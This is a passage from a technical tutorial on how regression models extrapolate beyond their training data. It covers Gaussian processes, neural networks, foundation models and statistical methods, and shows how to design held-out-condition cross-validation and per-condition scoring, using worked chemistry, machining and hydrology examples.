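One remedy is to put a more flexible model into each group. Linear models are the traditional choice, but Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* that linear models can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence, especially in groups with few samples. They instead use a Gaussian process in each group and switch to it gradually as a new input moves away from the group's training samples, so the tree's extrapolation depends on the Gaussian process.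 In their one-input example, the ordinary tree's predictions flatten at the edge of the data, while the modified tree continues the trend with a widening uncertainty interval.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a prior, an assumption about the function before any data. The prior consists of a mean m, often the average of the training targets, and a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs are related. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

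k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where s is the typical size of the function's departures from m, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the function changes appreciably. The prediction is

f̂(x) = m + Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with coefficients αᵢ that depend on the training data only. As x moves away from the data every term in the sum vanishes. The kernel falls to 61% of its maximum at one length scale, 14% at two and 1% at three. The prediction returns to m, and the standard deviation grows until it reaches s, where it stops.

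For the chemist, a model that returns to the average would do worse than the tree's constant prediction. The average of ln k over the six temperatures is 3.5 below the true value at 400 K, so k would be too low by a factor of 34. If s equals the spread of the training targets, which is about 1, the 95% interval of roughly ±2 also misses the true value. The interval correctly widens where the data run out, but its final width reflects the prior and does not depend on the law.

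How soon this happens depends on ℓ, which the software normally estimates from the data. With a length scale of 15 K, the prediction at 400 K would have returned to the average. Data as smooth as the chemist's would usually give a much longer length scale, and the curve would continue its trend for some distance. A linear kernel instead gives a straight line, and a periodic kernel repeats the pattern it has fitted. If the Gaussian process models only the errors of a physical equation, as in Grewe and Frochte's hybrid, a prior mean of zero makes the combined prediction return to the equation's.

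### Neural networks

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As we move outwards from the origin in a fixed direction, each unit's input eventually stays positive or stays at or below zero, so the whole network becomes linear in that direction.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens soon after the data end. For a direction v they proved that

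[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)]/h → β

as t grows, where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers networks with two layers in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99. The networks accordingly failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

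In the Arrhenius example, a network that matched the law perfectly up to 350 K and then continued along the tangent would overpredict k at 400 K by about 36%. That error is much smaller than a forest's because the law is nearly straight over that distance.

Even when the true law is linear, a neural network may not extrapolate it correctly. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs surround the origin in all directions. Extrapolation was much worse when one input was constant in training or when several inputs took only negative values. Centring each column on its mean solves part of this problem, but it doesn't help with a column that never varies, such as alloy hardness in a dataset with one alloy. Xu and colleagues suggest building the known nonlinearity into the inputs or the structure of the network,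 so that the network only has to learn a linear relationship. For the chemist, this would mean supplying 1/T instead of T and predicting ln k.

The tanh function levels off, approaching 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones, so a network that outputs a weighted sum of tanh units cannot predict above a fixed maximum.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this ceiling for a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that predicts river discharge. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and keeps an internal memory. Gates, which are units with outputs between 0 and 1, control what enters and leaves the memory. The team trained five LSTMs on ten years of daily weather and discharge from 196 Swiss river catchments. On a later five-year period, the median catchment had a Nash–Sutcliffe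 efficiency of 0.84, a score with the same formula as R².

The last step of the network is ŷ = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ, where each of the 64 hidden values hᵢ lies between −1 and 1. ŷ therefore stays below b + Σ|wᵢ| for any weather input. Across the trained networks, this limit averaged 73 mm of water per day, measured as depth over the catchment. The largest discharge in the training data was 183 mm per day, and discharge exceeded 73 mm on 66 training days. The networks could not reproduce these floods even though every pass through the training data included them. A forest's predictions are limited instead by the largest value in its training data.

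The networks' predictions did not reach even this limit. Baste and colleagues replaced heavy rainfall on 201 dates in 25 catchments with statistical estimates of the rainfall expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest discharge the LSTM predicted was 60 mm per day, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Rain of 1,000 mm per day for three or five days did not produce a higher prediction.

In the three catchments with the strongest response, rainfall increased by 39% from the 50-year to the 300-year storm, while predicted discharge increased by 6%. A hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional hydrological model, predicted a 51% increase in discharge. Nobody has measured floods for these artificial storms, so the comparison rests on what hydrologists expect. Changing only the rainfall may also have produced unrealistic weather.

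Enlarging the network to 256 hidden values and adding training data from 531 American catchments raised the theoretical limit to 194 mm per day and the highest prediction to 110. The training maxima were 183 in Switzerland and 299 in the United States. Saturated memory cells explain only part of the shortfall, since in one-day storms the gates kept much of the rainfall signal out of the memory. Baste and colleagues could not establish why training had produced weights that did this. Days above 73 mm make up about 0.01% of the data, so fitting them does little to reduce the average squared error that the network is trained to minimise.

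### Physical laws

The form of a physical law is chosen independently of the data at hand, which are used only to fit a few constants. This is why the chemist's linear fit in 1/T predicts well at 400 K, if the same mechanism still controls the reaction there.

Suppose the reaction takes place inside a porous catalyst. Once it uses up reactants faster than they can diffuse into the pores, the apparent activation energy falls to about half. If this happens at 370 K, the line in 1/T overpredicts the rate at 400 K by a factor of 1.8. All 60 measurements between 300 and 350 K would be unchanged, and so would every score calculated from them.

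Baste and colleagues note that the mechanism may change in extreme floods, when water begins to run off over the surface instead of flowing mostly underground. As more of the ground becomes saturated, each additional millimetre of rain should produce more runoff than the last. The hybrid model responds almost in proportion to the rain, because its conventional part consists of linear reservoirs, stores that drain at a rate proportional to their content. Its predictions have no upper limit, but it may still underestimate the largest floods.

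### Tabular foundation models and a damped oscillator

No simple formula describes what a tabular foundation model predicts outside the data. Its predictions there depend on the millions of tables it was pretrained on, so one has to test them.

In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation on a damped harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring whose swings shrink over time. They took 200 noise-free samples of its position between t = 0 and t = 2 and asked for predictions up to t = 6. Amplitude, damping, frequency and phase determine the whole curve, so anyone who knew the equation could recover these four constants from the samples and continue the curve exactly.

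One test on oscillating data covered four foundation models (TabPFN-3, TabICLv2, Real-TabPFN-2.5 and TabDPT), a Gaussian process and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. All six followed the oscillation within the sampled range, but none continued it beyond that range. The foundation models settled to a constant within roughly half a period. CatBoost kept predicting the last observed value, as the formula for trees implies.

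TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 settled near zero, where the real oscillator comes to rest. Tenachi and colleagues consider this better than holding the last value. But it is weak evidence of physical knowledge, because a model that returned to the average of an oscillating signal would also end up near zero.

Two of the models showed traces of an oscillation. TabDPT followed the signal for about a quarter of a period before flattening. TabICLv2 gives a probability distribution for each prediction, and beyond t = 2 its distribution had wave-like bands. To check whether the bands were in the right places, Tenachi and colleagues slid the true curve along the time axis in 201 steps covering one period and measured how much of the predicted probability lay along the curve at each step. If the model had learned the phase, the unshifted curve would have ranked first. It ranked 98th of 201 for TabICLv2 and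 157th for TabPFN-3, so the bands had the scale of an oscillation but were not aligned with the true signal.

The foundation models' uncertainty estimates were also wrong within the range of the data, where densely spaced, noiseless samples leave almost nothing uncertain. The three models that provide intervals had widths of 0.010 to 0.020 in normalised units, compared with about 0.00001 for the Gaussian process. The test covers one system with one input, and the comparison of the curves is mostly visual, although the same paper ranks the models on data from 316 physical equations.

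### Assumptions that statisticians have proposed

Assumptions weaker than a full physical law can still restrict a function outside the data. One family of methods limits the function's derivatives. Pfister and Bühlmann, as described by Engelke and colleagues, assume that derivatives of a chosen order are no more extreme outside the data than inside, and obtain upper and lower bounds for the function.

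The chemist could apply this idea to the second derivative of ln k, which measures how sharply the curve bends. If we know the curve exactly up to 350 K and assume that its second derivative stays within the range observed there, the predicted rate at 400 K is 4% to 22% below the true one. This range is much narrower than the factor of 33 from a limit on the slope, but it just misses the true value because the Arrhenius curve bends less above 350 K than anywhere in the data.

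Shen and Meinshausen assume that measurements scatter because the true input differs from the nominal one. They call this a pre-additive noise model and write it as Y = g(X + η). A thermostat set to 350 K might hold the vessel at 347 K in one run and 353 K in another, so the highest rates recorded at that setting carry information about g above 350 K. In the usual model, Y = g(X) + ε, the scatter is error in the measured output, and replicates at 350 K provide information about g only at 350 K.

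Engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen, uses a neural network to fit the whole distribution of outputs at each input. It assumes that the output is g(x + η), where noise η is added to the input x before the function g is applied. The spread of outputs near the edge of the data therefore carries information about g beyond it, which a fit to the average would discard. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, if g is strictly increasing or decreasing and nonlinear, the distribution of the data determines it up to x_max + η_max, the highest input plus the largest noise. Beyond that, if the slope of g is at most L, the uncertainty in the median at a distance δ from the data is L(δ − η_max) instead of Lδ.

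This gains the chemist very little. If all the scatter of 0.1 in ln k comes from the thermostat, a slope of about 0.05 per kelvin at 350 K means the temperature fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2 K, so even the most extreme runs reach only about 356 K. The gain is larger where inputs vary widely. For a special case with a quadratic law and two measured inputs, Shen and Meinshausen prove an error bound for the fitted coefficients that shrinks with the cube root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. If the noise in this case is instead of the usual kind, engression reverts to approximately a straight line.

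Engression was tested on 590 prediction tasks built from real datasets in several fields, each with one input. In every task, the training samples lay on one side of some input value and the test samples on the other. Engression's mean squared error was more than 10% above that of the best method in 28% of the tasks, compared with 54% for linear regression, 56% for an ordinary neural network trained on squared error and 83% for a method based on random forests. Engression is a reasonable candidate when no law is available, although a straight line was often second best in these tasks, probably because many of the relations were nearly linear beyond the training range.

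Buriticá and Engelke's method, progression, assumes instead that the relation between input and output becomes simple for extreme values. The first step replaces each variable by a transformed version, X* or Y*, that follows a standard bell-like distribution with a sharp peak, the Laplace distribution. On this scale, they assume that for large x* the median of Y* is approximately

a x* + b (x*)^β, with a between −1 and 1 and β between 0 and 1.

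In practice they drop the power, fit a straight line to the tail, and transform the predictions back. They show that the assumption holds for many models with ordinary additive noise, provided the noise is no more prone to extreme values than the signal. Under this assumption, the relative error of the predicted median tends to zero as the data extend further into the tail, up to an extrapolation limit that depends on the two distributions.

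Buriticá and Engelke's method estimates the tails of a variable's distribution, so it suits variables that vary randomly in nature, such as rainfall or temperature. It doesn't suit a grid of five pressures chosen by an engineer, which has no tail to estimate. Small samples are another obstacle. The simulations used 1,000 samples and estimated the tails from the most extreme 100 at each end. With 50 samples, the same rule would leave five at each end.

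### Prediction intervals at new conditions

Conformal prediction is a popular way to construct a prediction interval, because it works with any model and its guarantee doesn't depend on the model being right. In its simplest form, the scientist fits a model to part of the data and uses it to predict n other samples, the calibration set. For an interval meant to contain 90% of new measurements, the scientist sorts the n absolute errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. The interval is the prediction plus or minus that error.

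The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration samples and the new sample could swap places without changing their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list, so it falls at or below the chosen position with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the model is poor, but its large errors then make the interval wide.

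The argument fails at its first step for a new condition, because an error at 400 K is not exchangeable with errors between 300 and 350 K and will usually be larger than all of them. For the chemist's line in T, a large calibration set drawn at random from the six temperatures gives a 90% interval of about ±0.18 in ln k. The line's error at 400 K is 0.77, so the interval almost never contains a new measurement there. The table of means has an interval of similar width and an error of 2.1 at 400 K. The line in 1/T has an interval of ±0.17 that contains about 87% of new measurements at 400 K, but only because the law is right.

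Under covariate shift, statisticians can restore the coverage guarantee by weighting each calibration error by q(x)/p(x), as in weighted cross-validation. Shen and Meinshausen point out that these weights tend to infinity where the training density tends to zero. The new point's weight then exceeds the combined weight of the calibration samples, and the only interval with guaranteed coverage is infinitely wide. Such an interval at least shows that the data don't constrain the prediction, whereas weighted cross-validation gave all the chemist's models a score of zero.

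Small calibration sets cause the same difficulty even without distribution shift. Engelke and colleagues note that the standard method fails when the permitted miss rate is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration samples. A 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration samples, a large share of a 50-sample dataset.

A prediction interval for a new alloy or batch can be built from the errors on whole held-out alloys or batches instead of individual samples. If the new batch is drawn at random from the same population as the old ones, its error is exchangeable with the errors on batches left out of training, and 19 such batches are enough for a 95% interval. This argument does not apply to a prediction at 400 K, because the chemist chose that temperature to lie beyond all those in the data.

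## Choosing which conditions to hold out and how to score them

A held-out condition split removes every sample of one or more conditions from the training data and tests the model on them. Unlike random cross-validation, it makes the model predict where it has no measurements. The score depends heavily on which conditions the scientist removes, so that choice should follow from the intended use. The work goes in this order:

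1. Name the intended use.
2. Find the unit that will be new there, such as a temperature, a batch or a laboratory.
3. Keep all samples of a unit on the same side of the split.
4. Hold out units that are about as far from the remaining data as the intended conditions are from the whole dataset.
5. Fit every preprocessing step on the training data alone, and repeat it for each split.
6. Score each held-out condition separately, next to some simple baselines.

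### From the intended use to a split

The new unit is not always obvious, because many datasets have several levels. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) gives the example of school results, where students belong to classes, classes to schools and schools to regions. Predicting the grade of a new student in a known class is a different task from predicting grades in a new school, and leave-one-out cross-validation tests only the first.

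Holding out whole groups can also be the wrong choice. *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* (2026) discusses surveys that estimate how common something is in each of many areas. Leave-one-area-out cross-validation predicts each area without its own survey data, but the published estimate will use those data, so the test measures the error for an area that nobody surveyed. Similarly, if a workshop always mills two trial pockets in a new batch of metal before starting production, the test should leave two pockets from each held-out batch in the training data.

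For the workshop with the Inconel data, the list of intended uses leads to these splits.

| Intended use | Conditions to hold out | How the test differs from the use |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 bar | 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 bar, one at a time | The nearest pressure is a full step away instead of half a step, so the test is harder |
| A combination missing from the grid | Each measured combination, one at a time | Similar, if the missing combination has as many measured neighbours |
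| 6,000 bar | 5,000 bar | The jet's kinetic energy rises by 40% instead of 31%, but from a lower pressure |
| A titanium alloy | No split is possible | The data cover one alloy |
| Settings close to surface glazing | The conditions closest to glazing | Only four measured points lie at the boundary |

The fifth step concerns anything the scientist computes from the data before fitting, such as column scales, values to fill gaps or a selection of inputs. Baygin and colleagues include all of these in the procedure being tested, because each can carry information from the test samples into the model.

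One such leak is specific to grouped data. Suppose an engineer subtracts each batch's mean hardness from its measurements to remove differences between batches, and then holds out whole batches. The held-out batch's mean comes from its own measurements, which nobody will have for a future batch. If batch means vary with a standard deviation of 5 units and samples within a batch with a standard deviation of 1, the measured error will be about 1 when the real error is about 5. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) makes the same point about scores that centre predictions on the test groups' means, because such scores use the values the model is supposed to predict.

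### Leaving out one condition at a time

The simplest design is to hold out each condition in turn, refit the model on the others and predict the missing one. The chemist would need six fits, each on 50 measurements. The table gives the systematic error (prediction minus truth, in ln k) at each held-out temperature, excluding measurement noise. When two measured temperatures are equally near the held-out one, the table of means uses the lower.

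| Held-out temperature | Straight line in T | Table of condition means |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | +0.13 | +0.65 |
| 310 K | −0.02 | −0.65 |
| 320 K | −0.06 | −0.61 |
| 330 K | −0.06 | −0.57 |
| 340 K | −0.01 | −0.54 |
| 350 K | +0.12 | −0.51 |

The line in 1/T has no systematic error at any of the held-out conditions. The table of means is off by about 0.6 at all of them, six times the measurement noise, although its expected RMSE in random cross-validation was 0.105. Any one of the six splits would be enough to reject the table.

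The line in T is harder to catch. With 350 K held out, its prediction there is 0.12 too high. The chemist compares this prediction with the mean of the ten measurements at 350 K, and the difference has a standard error of

σ √(h + 1/10) = 0.1 × √(0.11 + 0.10) = 0.046,

where h is the leverage of 350 K for a line fitted to the other five temperatures. The misfit is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, so the chemist would probably notice it. In random cross-validation, the expected difference between the two lines was only 1.7 standard errors.

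Holding out any of the four interior temperatures would not reveal the problem. The line's errors there are between 0.01 and 0.06, at most 1.7 standard errors, because the model is interpolating between measurements on both sides. Only holding out the lowest or highest temperature tests extrapolation. Pooling all six splits hides much of the difference between the models. The pooled RMSE is 0.130 for the line in T and 0.103 for the line in 1/T, which looks like a minor advantage for the line in 1/T.

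Endpoints are harder to predict than interior points in other datasets too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of interventions on neural networks, measures effects at five evenly spaced strengths. When the researchers withheld each strength in turn, their fits missed the effects at the three interior strengths by 1.4 to 1.6 standard errors and those at the two endpoints by about 3.0.

*Thermodynamics and dynamics of non-compact prismatic dislocation loops* (2026) fits simple formulas for three quantities to simulations of eight clusters of extra atoms in a metal crystal, then tests the fits by leaving out each cluster in turn. For two of the formulas, the largest error came at a boundary of the sampled range. In one case, the boundary error was 0.129 and the average over all eight clusters was 0.035, so a single cluster contributed nearly half of the total error. The paper attributes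 the large errors to extrapolation and describes the fits as robust overall. That is reasonable for clusters inside the sampled range, but the boundary errors are more relevant to clusters outside it, and there is only one in each direction.

With the Inconel data, holding out each of the five pressures in turn gives two extrapolation tests and three interpolation tests. If the model will be used at 6,000 bar, the score at 5,000 bar is the relevant one. Holding out 1,000 bar tests extrapolation to lower pressures, where the physics may be different.

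### Matching the distance

Even holding out the highest temperature may test the model too close to its training data. The line in T is wrong by 0.12 at a held-out 350 K and by 0.77 at 400 K. The held-out temperature was 10 K beyond the training data, whereas the reactor will run 50 K beyond the full data set. The chemist can test longer extrapolations by removing more of the highest temperatures from the training data and predicting 350 K each time.

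| Training temperatures | Distance to 350 K | Error of the line in T at 350 K | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 340 K | 10 K | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| 300 to 330 K | 20 K | 0.19 | 3.2 |
| 300 to 320 K | 30 K | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 300 and 310 K | 40 K | 0.37 | 1.8 |

The errors grow steadily, but a chemist who continued the trend to 50 K would expect an error of slightly under 0.5, well short of 0.77. The reason is that each step also shortens the training range. For a line fitted to a gently curved function, the error at a distance u from the centre of the training data is approximately

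½ |g″| (u² − v),

where g″ is the second derivative of the function and v is the variance of the training temperatures. In the last row of the table, 350 K is 45 K from the centre of the training data. For the reactor, the distance is 75 K. No split of these data can reproduce it, because the measured range is only 50 K wide. The chemist can report how the error grows with distance, but would need a measurement above 350 K to test the prediction more directly.

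Removing more data also makes the test noisier. The evidence against the line in T is strongest when the chemist trains on 300 to 330 K, and it weakens to 1.8 standard errors when only two temperatures are left.

*Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) avoids this trade-off by studying heat flow in a rod, where a formula gives the true answer. The model trains on a fixed range of times, and the test points start just outside it and move further away.

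Statisticians who make maps from scattered measurements have automated the matching. They compute the distance from each place on the intended map to the nearest measurement, then choose folds that put the held-out measurements at similar distances from the remaining ones. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) does this for a map of South America. With random folds, the held-out points were about as close to the training data as the training points were to each other, and the model scored much better than with matched folds.

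*Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next* (Castruccio, 2026) applied the same idea to five past contests. In one, entrants predicted land temperatures in regions that clouds had hidden from a satellite. Using only the positions of the points, the rule chose folds shaped like the clouds over random folds and blocks. Cross-validation with these folds ranked the models much as the real test did. In earlier runs with generic k-means blocks, which were not fully comparable, the cross-validation and test rankings were negatively correlated. Even the cloud-shaped folds gave errors a median of 21% below those of the real test, and they did not identify the best model.

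The choice of folds mattered in that contest because the methods performed similarly near the data. Within three pixels of an observed pixel, four to seven methods were within 5% of the best, but more than seven pixels away, only one was.

Nearest-neighbour distance alone cannot distinguish extrapolation from interpolation. When the chemist leaves out one temperature at a time, every held-out temperature is 10 K from its nearest neighbour, whether it is at the edge or in the middle. The distance therefore has to be combined with a check on whether the training data surround the held-out condition. When the intended distance is known, *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) suggests that a single split at that distance may be better than cross-validation, whose folds cannot all be equally far from their training data. For the workshop, that would be one test at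 5,000 bar, without averaging in the other pressures.

Some datasets have no clear conditions, for example readings taken continuously along a river. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) holds out each sample together with the samples most strongly correlated with it, according to the fitted model being tested. A setting m determines how many levels of correlation to remove, and therefore how far the test extrapolates. The paper suggests m = 3 if there is no information about the intended distance. If the model estimates the correlations poorly, the held-out groups will be poorly chosen too.

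### Batches, sites and studies

For groups without an order, such as batches, laboratories or published studies, the scientist holds out one group at a time. Every group is equally new in principle when held out, because unordered groups have no extremes. The average error over the held-out groups estimates the error on another group from the same population. If the groups were chosen for convenience, as laboratories often are, the next group may be less like them than they are like each other.

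The same data can support several tests of extrapolation. *Approaches for enhancing extrapolability in process-based and data-driven models in hydrology* (2024) describes how researchers test evaporation models by leaving out a year or a site. Leaving out a year tests predictions for a new period at known sites, while leaving out a site tests predictions for a place without instruments, though the training data still include the same years, with their droughts and wet spells, from other sites. To test predictions for a new site in a new year, researchers have to remove both from training.

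Leaving out whole groups fails as a test when the groups coincide with other variables. If a laboratory produced one batch at each temperature, leaving out a batch also leaves out a temperature, and a large error could come from the new batch or the new temperature. The error estimate is also noisy when there are few groups, and no splitting rule will fix that.

### Clusters found by an algorithm

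Many materials datasets have no recorded groups but contain many variants of a few parent compounds. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018), in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?*, point out that one copper-oxide superconductor in the training data then serves as a lookup table for all its relatives. They designed leave-one-cluster-out (LOCO) cross-validation for this situation. It has four steps:

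1. Rescale each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Divide the samples into k clusters with the k-means algorithm. It starts from k centres, assigns each sample to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until the assignments settle.
3. Leave out each cluster in turn, train on the others and predict it.
4. Repeat for every k from 2 to 10, and report the median score and its standard deviation across k.

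LOCO tests how well a model predicts a kind of sample unlike the rest, measuring similarity by distances between rows of the table. It is still used in industry. Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Citrine Informatics*, describe it as the validation method of a commercial materials platform made by the company where several of LOCO's inventors worked.

K-means does not control cluster sizes. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022) note in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* that clusters of materials can differ in size by orders of magnitude. If one cluster holds 90% of the samples, the model tested on it trains on the remaining 10%, so a poor score may reflect only the lack of training data.

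Rosset and Tibshirani's formula for the expected error of linear regression shows the approximate size of this effect. With 200 samples and ten inputs, ten-fold random cross-validation trains on 180 samples and has an expected squared error of 1.06σ². A model trained on 20 samples has an expected squared error of 2.11σ², about twice as much, even if its test samples come from the same distribution. To control for this, a scientist can train the same model on random subsets of 20 samples and predict the rest. Only the error above this control is due to extrapolation.

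Durdy and colleagues address this by transforming the inputs before clustering. Kernelised LOCO replaces each input x with exp(−γx²), with γ = 1 in their study, and runs k-means on the transformed values. The model can still train on any representation. Across ten datasets, the transformation made cluster sizes more even, and random forests more often learned enough from the remaining clusters to make usable predictions.

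More even clusters are not necessarily better tests of extrapolation. Durdy and colleagues say that evenness does not make clusters chemically sensible and that the transformation distorts distances. The better scores could also mean that the new clusters are less distinct and so easier to predict. The formula also gives the same value for x and −x. If the chemist's temperatures were measured in standard deviations from their mean, it would put 300 K and 350 K at the same point, and k-means would put the coldest and hottest conditions in one cluster. Composition fractions avoid this problem because they are never negative.

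The number of clusters, k, matters as much as their size. Meredig and colleagues generated 1,000 samples in three clusters from a known function of six inputs. When the clusters were tight, a random forest's predictions had a median correlation with the true values of 0.97 across k, but the standard deviation was 0.81. The correlation fell sharply near k = 3, where k-means recovers the true clusters. When k is above three, k-means has to split a true cluster, so some points close to the held-out group stay in the training data. Seven of the nine values of k are above three, so the median mostly reflects these easier tests, and the full curve of correlation against k is more informative.

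Splitting a small dataset by cluster can miss the requested proportions, because each cluster has to go entirely to one side. The documentation of astartes, a Python package for splitting data, applies k-means to 77 items from a fast-food menu. The example is set to put half the items in training and a quarter in the test set, but the actual split is 62% and 14%. The same page shows the Kennard–Stone algorithm, which does the opposite of what an extrapolation test needs. It starts by placing the two most distant samples in the training set and then keeps adding the sample furthest from those already chosen. The extremes therefore end up in training, and the test mostly measures interpolation.

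If the groups are already known, there is little reason to search for clusters. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) suggests that locations defined by people may make better groups than automatic partitions. In the chemist's data, for example, k-means with k = 3 would pair neighbouring temperatures, and leaving out the middle pair, 320 and 330 K, would test interpolation.

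### Sorted splits and the boundary

Extrapolation validation sorts the samples by one input variable, trains on the first 80% and tests on the last 20%. It then sorts in the opposite order, and repeats both for every variable. A further round sorts by leverage. This gives a separate error for extrapolating each variable upwards and downwards, so it can show that a model is safe to extrapolate in pressure but not in speed.

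Splitting the data at a fixed percentage can divide replicates of the same condition between the training and test sets. The chemist's first 48 samples include eight of the ten at 340 K, so the other two would be in the test set. The split should move to the nearest boundary between conditions. Splitting on one variable may also split the data on others. If pressure always rose with temperature in the experiment, a split on temperature is also a split on pressure.

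The method includes an index of how far each test extrapolates. For each variable, it adds up how far the test values lie outside the training range and divides by their total distance from the training mean. For 350 K predicted from 300 to 340 K, this is 10/30 = 0.33. For 400 K predicted from all six temperatures, it is 50/75 = 0.67, which correctly indicates that the test is easier than the real use. But training on 300 to 320 K and predicting 350 K gives 0.75, which suggests a harder test than the real use, even though the line in T is off by only 0.28, compared with 0.77 at 400 K. The index can mislead in this way because it is a ratio and doesn't measure how many kelvin the prediction has to cover.

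With several variables, a scientist can hold out the boundary, meaning every sample in which any variable has its lowest or highest value. This tests extrapolation in all directions at once and can also help in choosing a model, but it leaves much less data for training. The full Inconel grid has 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 combinations, of which only 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 are away from the boundary. The model would train on 27% of the grid, and the small training set would worsen its score, as it does in LOCO.

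A less demanding option is to hold out only the conditions at the end of the range nearest the intended use. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, did this for formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and the amount of training data. From 404 training runs they held out the three largest model sizes (36 runs) and, for each remaining size, the three largest amounts of data (66 runs). Seven additional runs lay beyond the grid in both variables. They scored these three sets separately, along with random points inside the grid, so a reader can see in which direction the formulas predict poorly.

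### Scoring each condition

A study should report a separate score for each held-out condition before averaging them. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) re-examined models that predict whether people would like a room to be warmer or cooler. Earlier studies had averaged scores over 100 to 150 random splits, and much of the improvement they reported came from a few people whose answers were trivially easy to predict. The average hid this because every random split tested these people together with others, but separate results for each person revealed it.

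R² is a poor score for a single condition. For example, if the ten measurements at 350 K are held out and all other temperatures are in the training data, the held-out targets differ only by noise, so even an accurate model gets an R² around zero or below. The table shows what the chemist should expect, with R² computed from expected squared errors.

| Prediction at 350 K | RMSE, in ln k | R² against the test mean | R² against the training mean |
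|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the training data | 1.65 | −302 | 0 |
| Nearest measured temperature | 0.52 | −29 | 0.90 |
| Straight line in T | 0.16 | −1.8 | 0.991 |
| Straight line in 1/T | 0.105 | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| True law | 0.100 | −0.1 | 0.996 |

Even the true law has a negative R² under the usual definition, which compares its predictions with the mean of the ten test values, the constant that fits those values best. A reader who sees −0.2 for the line in 1/T might discard an almost perfect model.

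Some researchers instead compare the errors with those from predicting the mean of the training data, which can be done without seeing the test data. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) uses this version, where a score of zero means the model does no better than the training mean. For held-out conditions, this version errs in the opposite direction and can be too generous. *Chemometric QSAR Modeling and In Silico Design of Antioxidant NO Donor Phenols* explains that the score rises as the test values move away from the training mean. At 350 K, the nearest-temperature prediction scores 0.90 even though its rate constant is 40% too low.

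Pooling the predictions from all six splits does not solve the problem either. The table of means is wrong by about 0.6 at every temperature, yet its pooled R² is 0.63 because ln k varies so much between 300 and 350 K.

*Representable but Unlearned* reports a real case in which a neural network had an R² of −93.78 on a group of 20 samples with a variance of only 0.000711. This corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.26, which is not large by the paper's account. The paper also reports that a constant offset in one group can make that group's R² negative. A negative R² therefore does not prove that a model has learned nothing.

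The RMSE or mean absolute error should therefore come first. It can be compared directly with the noise floor and with the error the application can tolerate. Videau and colleagues report R² only for interpolation and use the average percentage error elsewhere, because their extrapolation sets are small and cover a narrow range. For the chemist, an error in ln k is already close to a relative error, so an error of 0.12 means the predicted k is about 13% too high.

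Rank correlation can be a useful additional score if the held-out condition contains a real range of values. *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction* (2026) predicts people's ages from brain scans and holds out whole datasets, whose age distributions may differ greatly. It reports absolute error, R² and rank correlation. A model that overestimates everyone's age by five years still has a perfect rank correlation, which can help identify the error as an offset. If the held-out condition consists of replicates at a single temperature, they have no true order, and a rank correlation would only measure noise.

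An error also needs something to compare it with. Three baselines cost almost nothing:

- The mean of the training data. A model that cannot beat it has learned nothing useful for that condition.
- The measured value at the nearest condition. This shows how far one can get without any extrapolation at all. Meredig and colleagues proposed it as a standard benchmark, and in their superconductor data a random forest did not beat it under LOCO.
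- A straight line in the physical variables. At 350 K the chemist's line in T has an RMSE of 0.16, against 0.52 for the nearest temperature, so a complicated model with an RMSE of 0.3 would beat the other two baselines and still be a poor choice.

### How many conditions there really are

Samples from one held-out condition usually share most of their error. If a model is too high at 350 K, it is too high for all ten replicates. Let the shared part of the error have variance τ² and the part specific to each sample have variance σ². With c conditions of n samples each, the average error is about as precise as one from

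cn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), with ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

independent samples. Suppose the shared error is three times as large as the individual one, so that ρ = 0.9. Eight conditions with 20 samples each then count as 8.8 independent samples, not 160. With 200 samples each they count as 8.9.

The uncertainty of the score should reflect the number of independent errors. The relative standard error of an RMSE is approximately 1/√(2m) for m independent errors, so eight errors give 25%. Treating all 160 samples as independent would give 6%, which is too low. Baygin and colleagues similarly warn that scores from leaving out one medical centre at a time are very uncertain when there are few centres.

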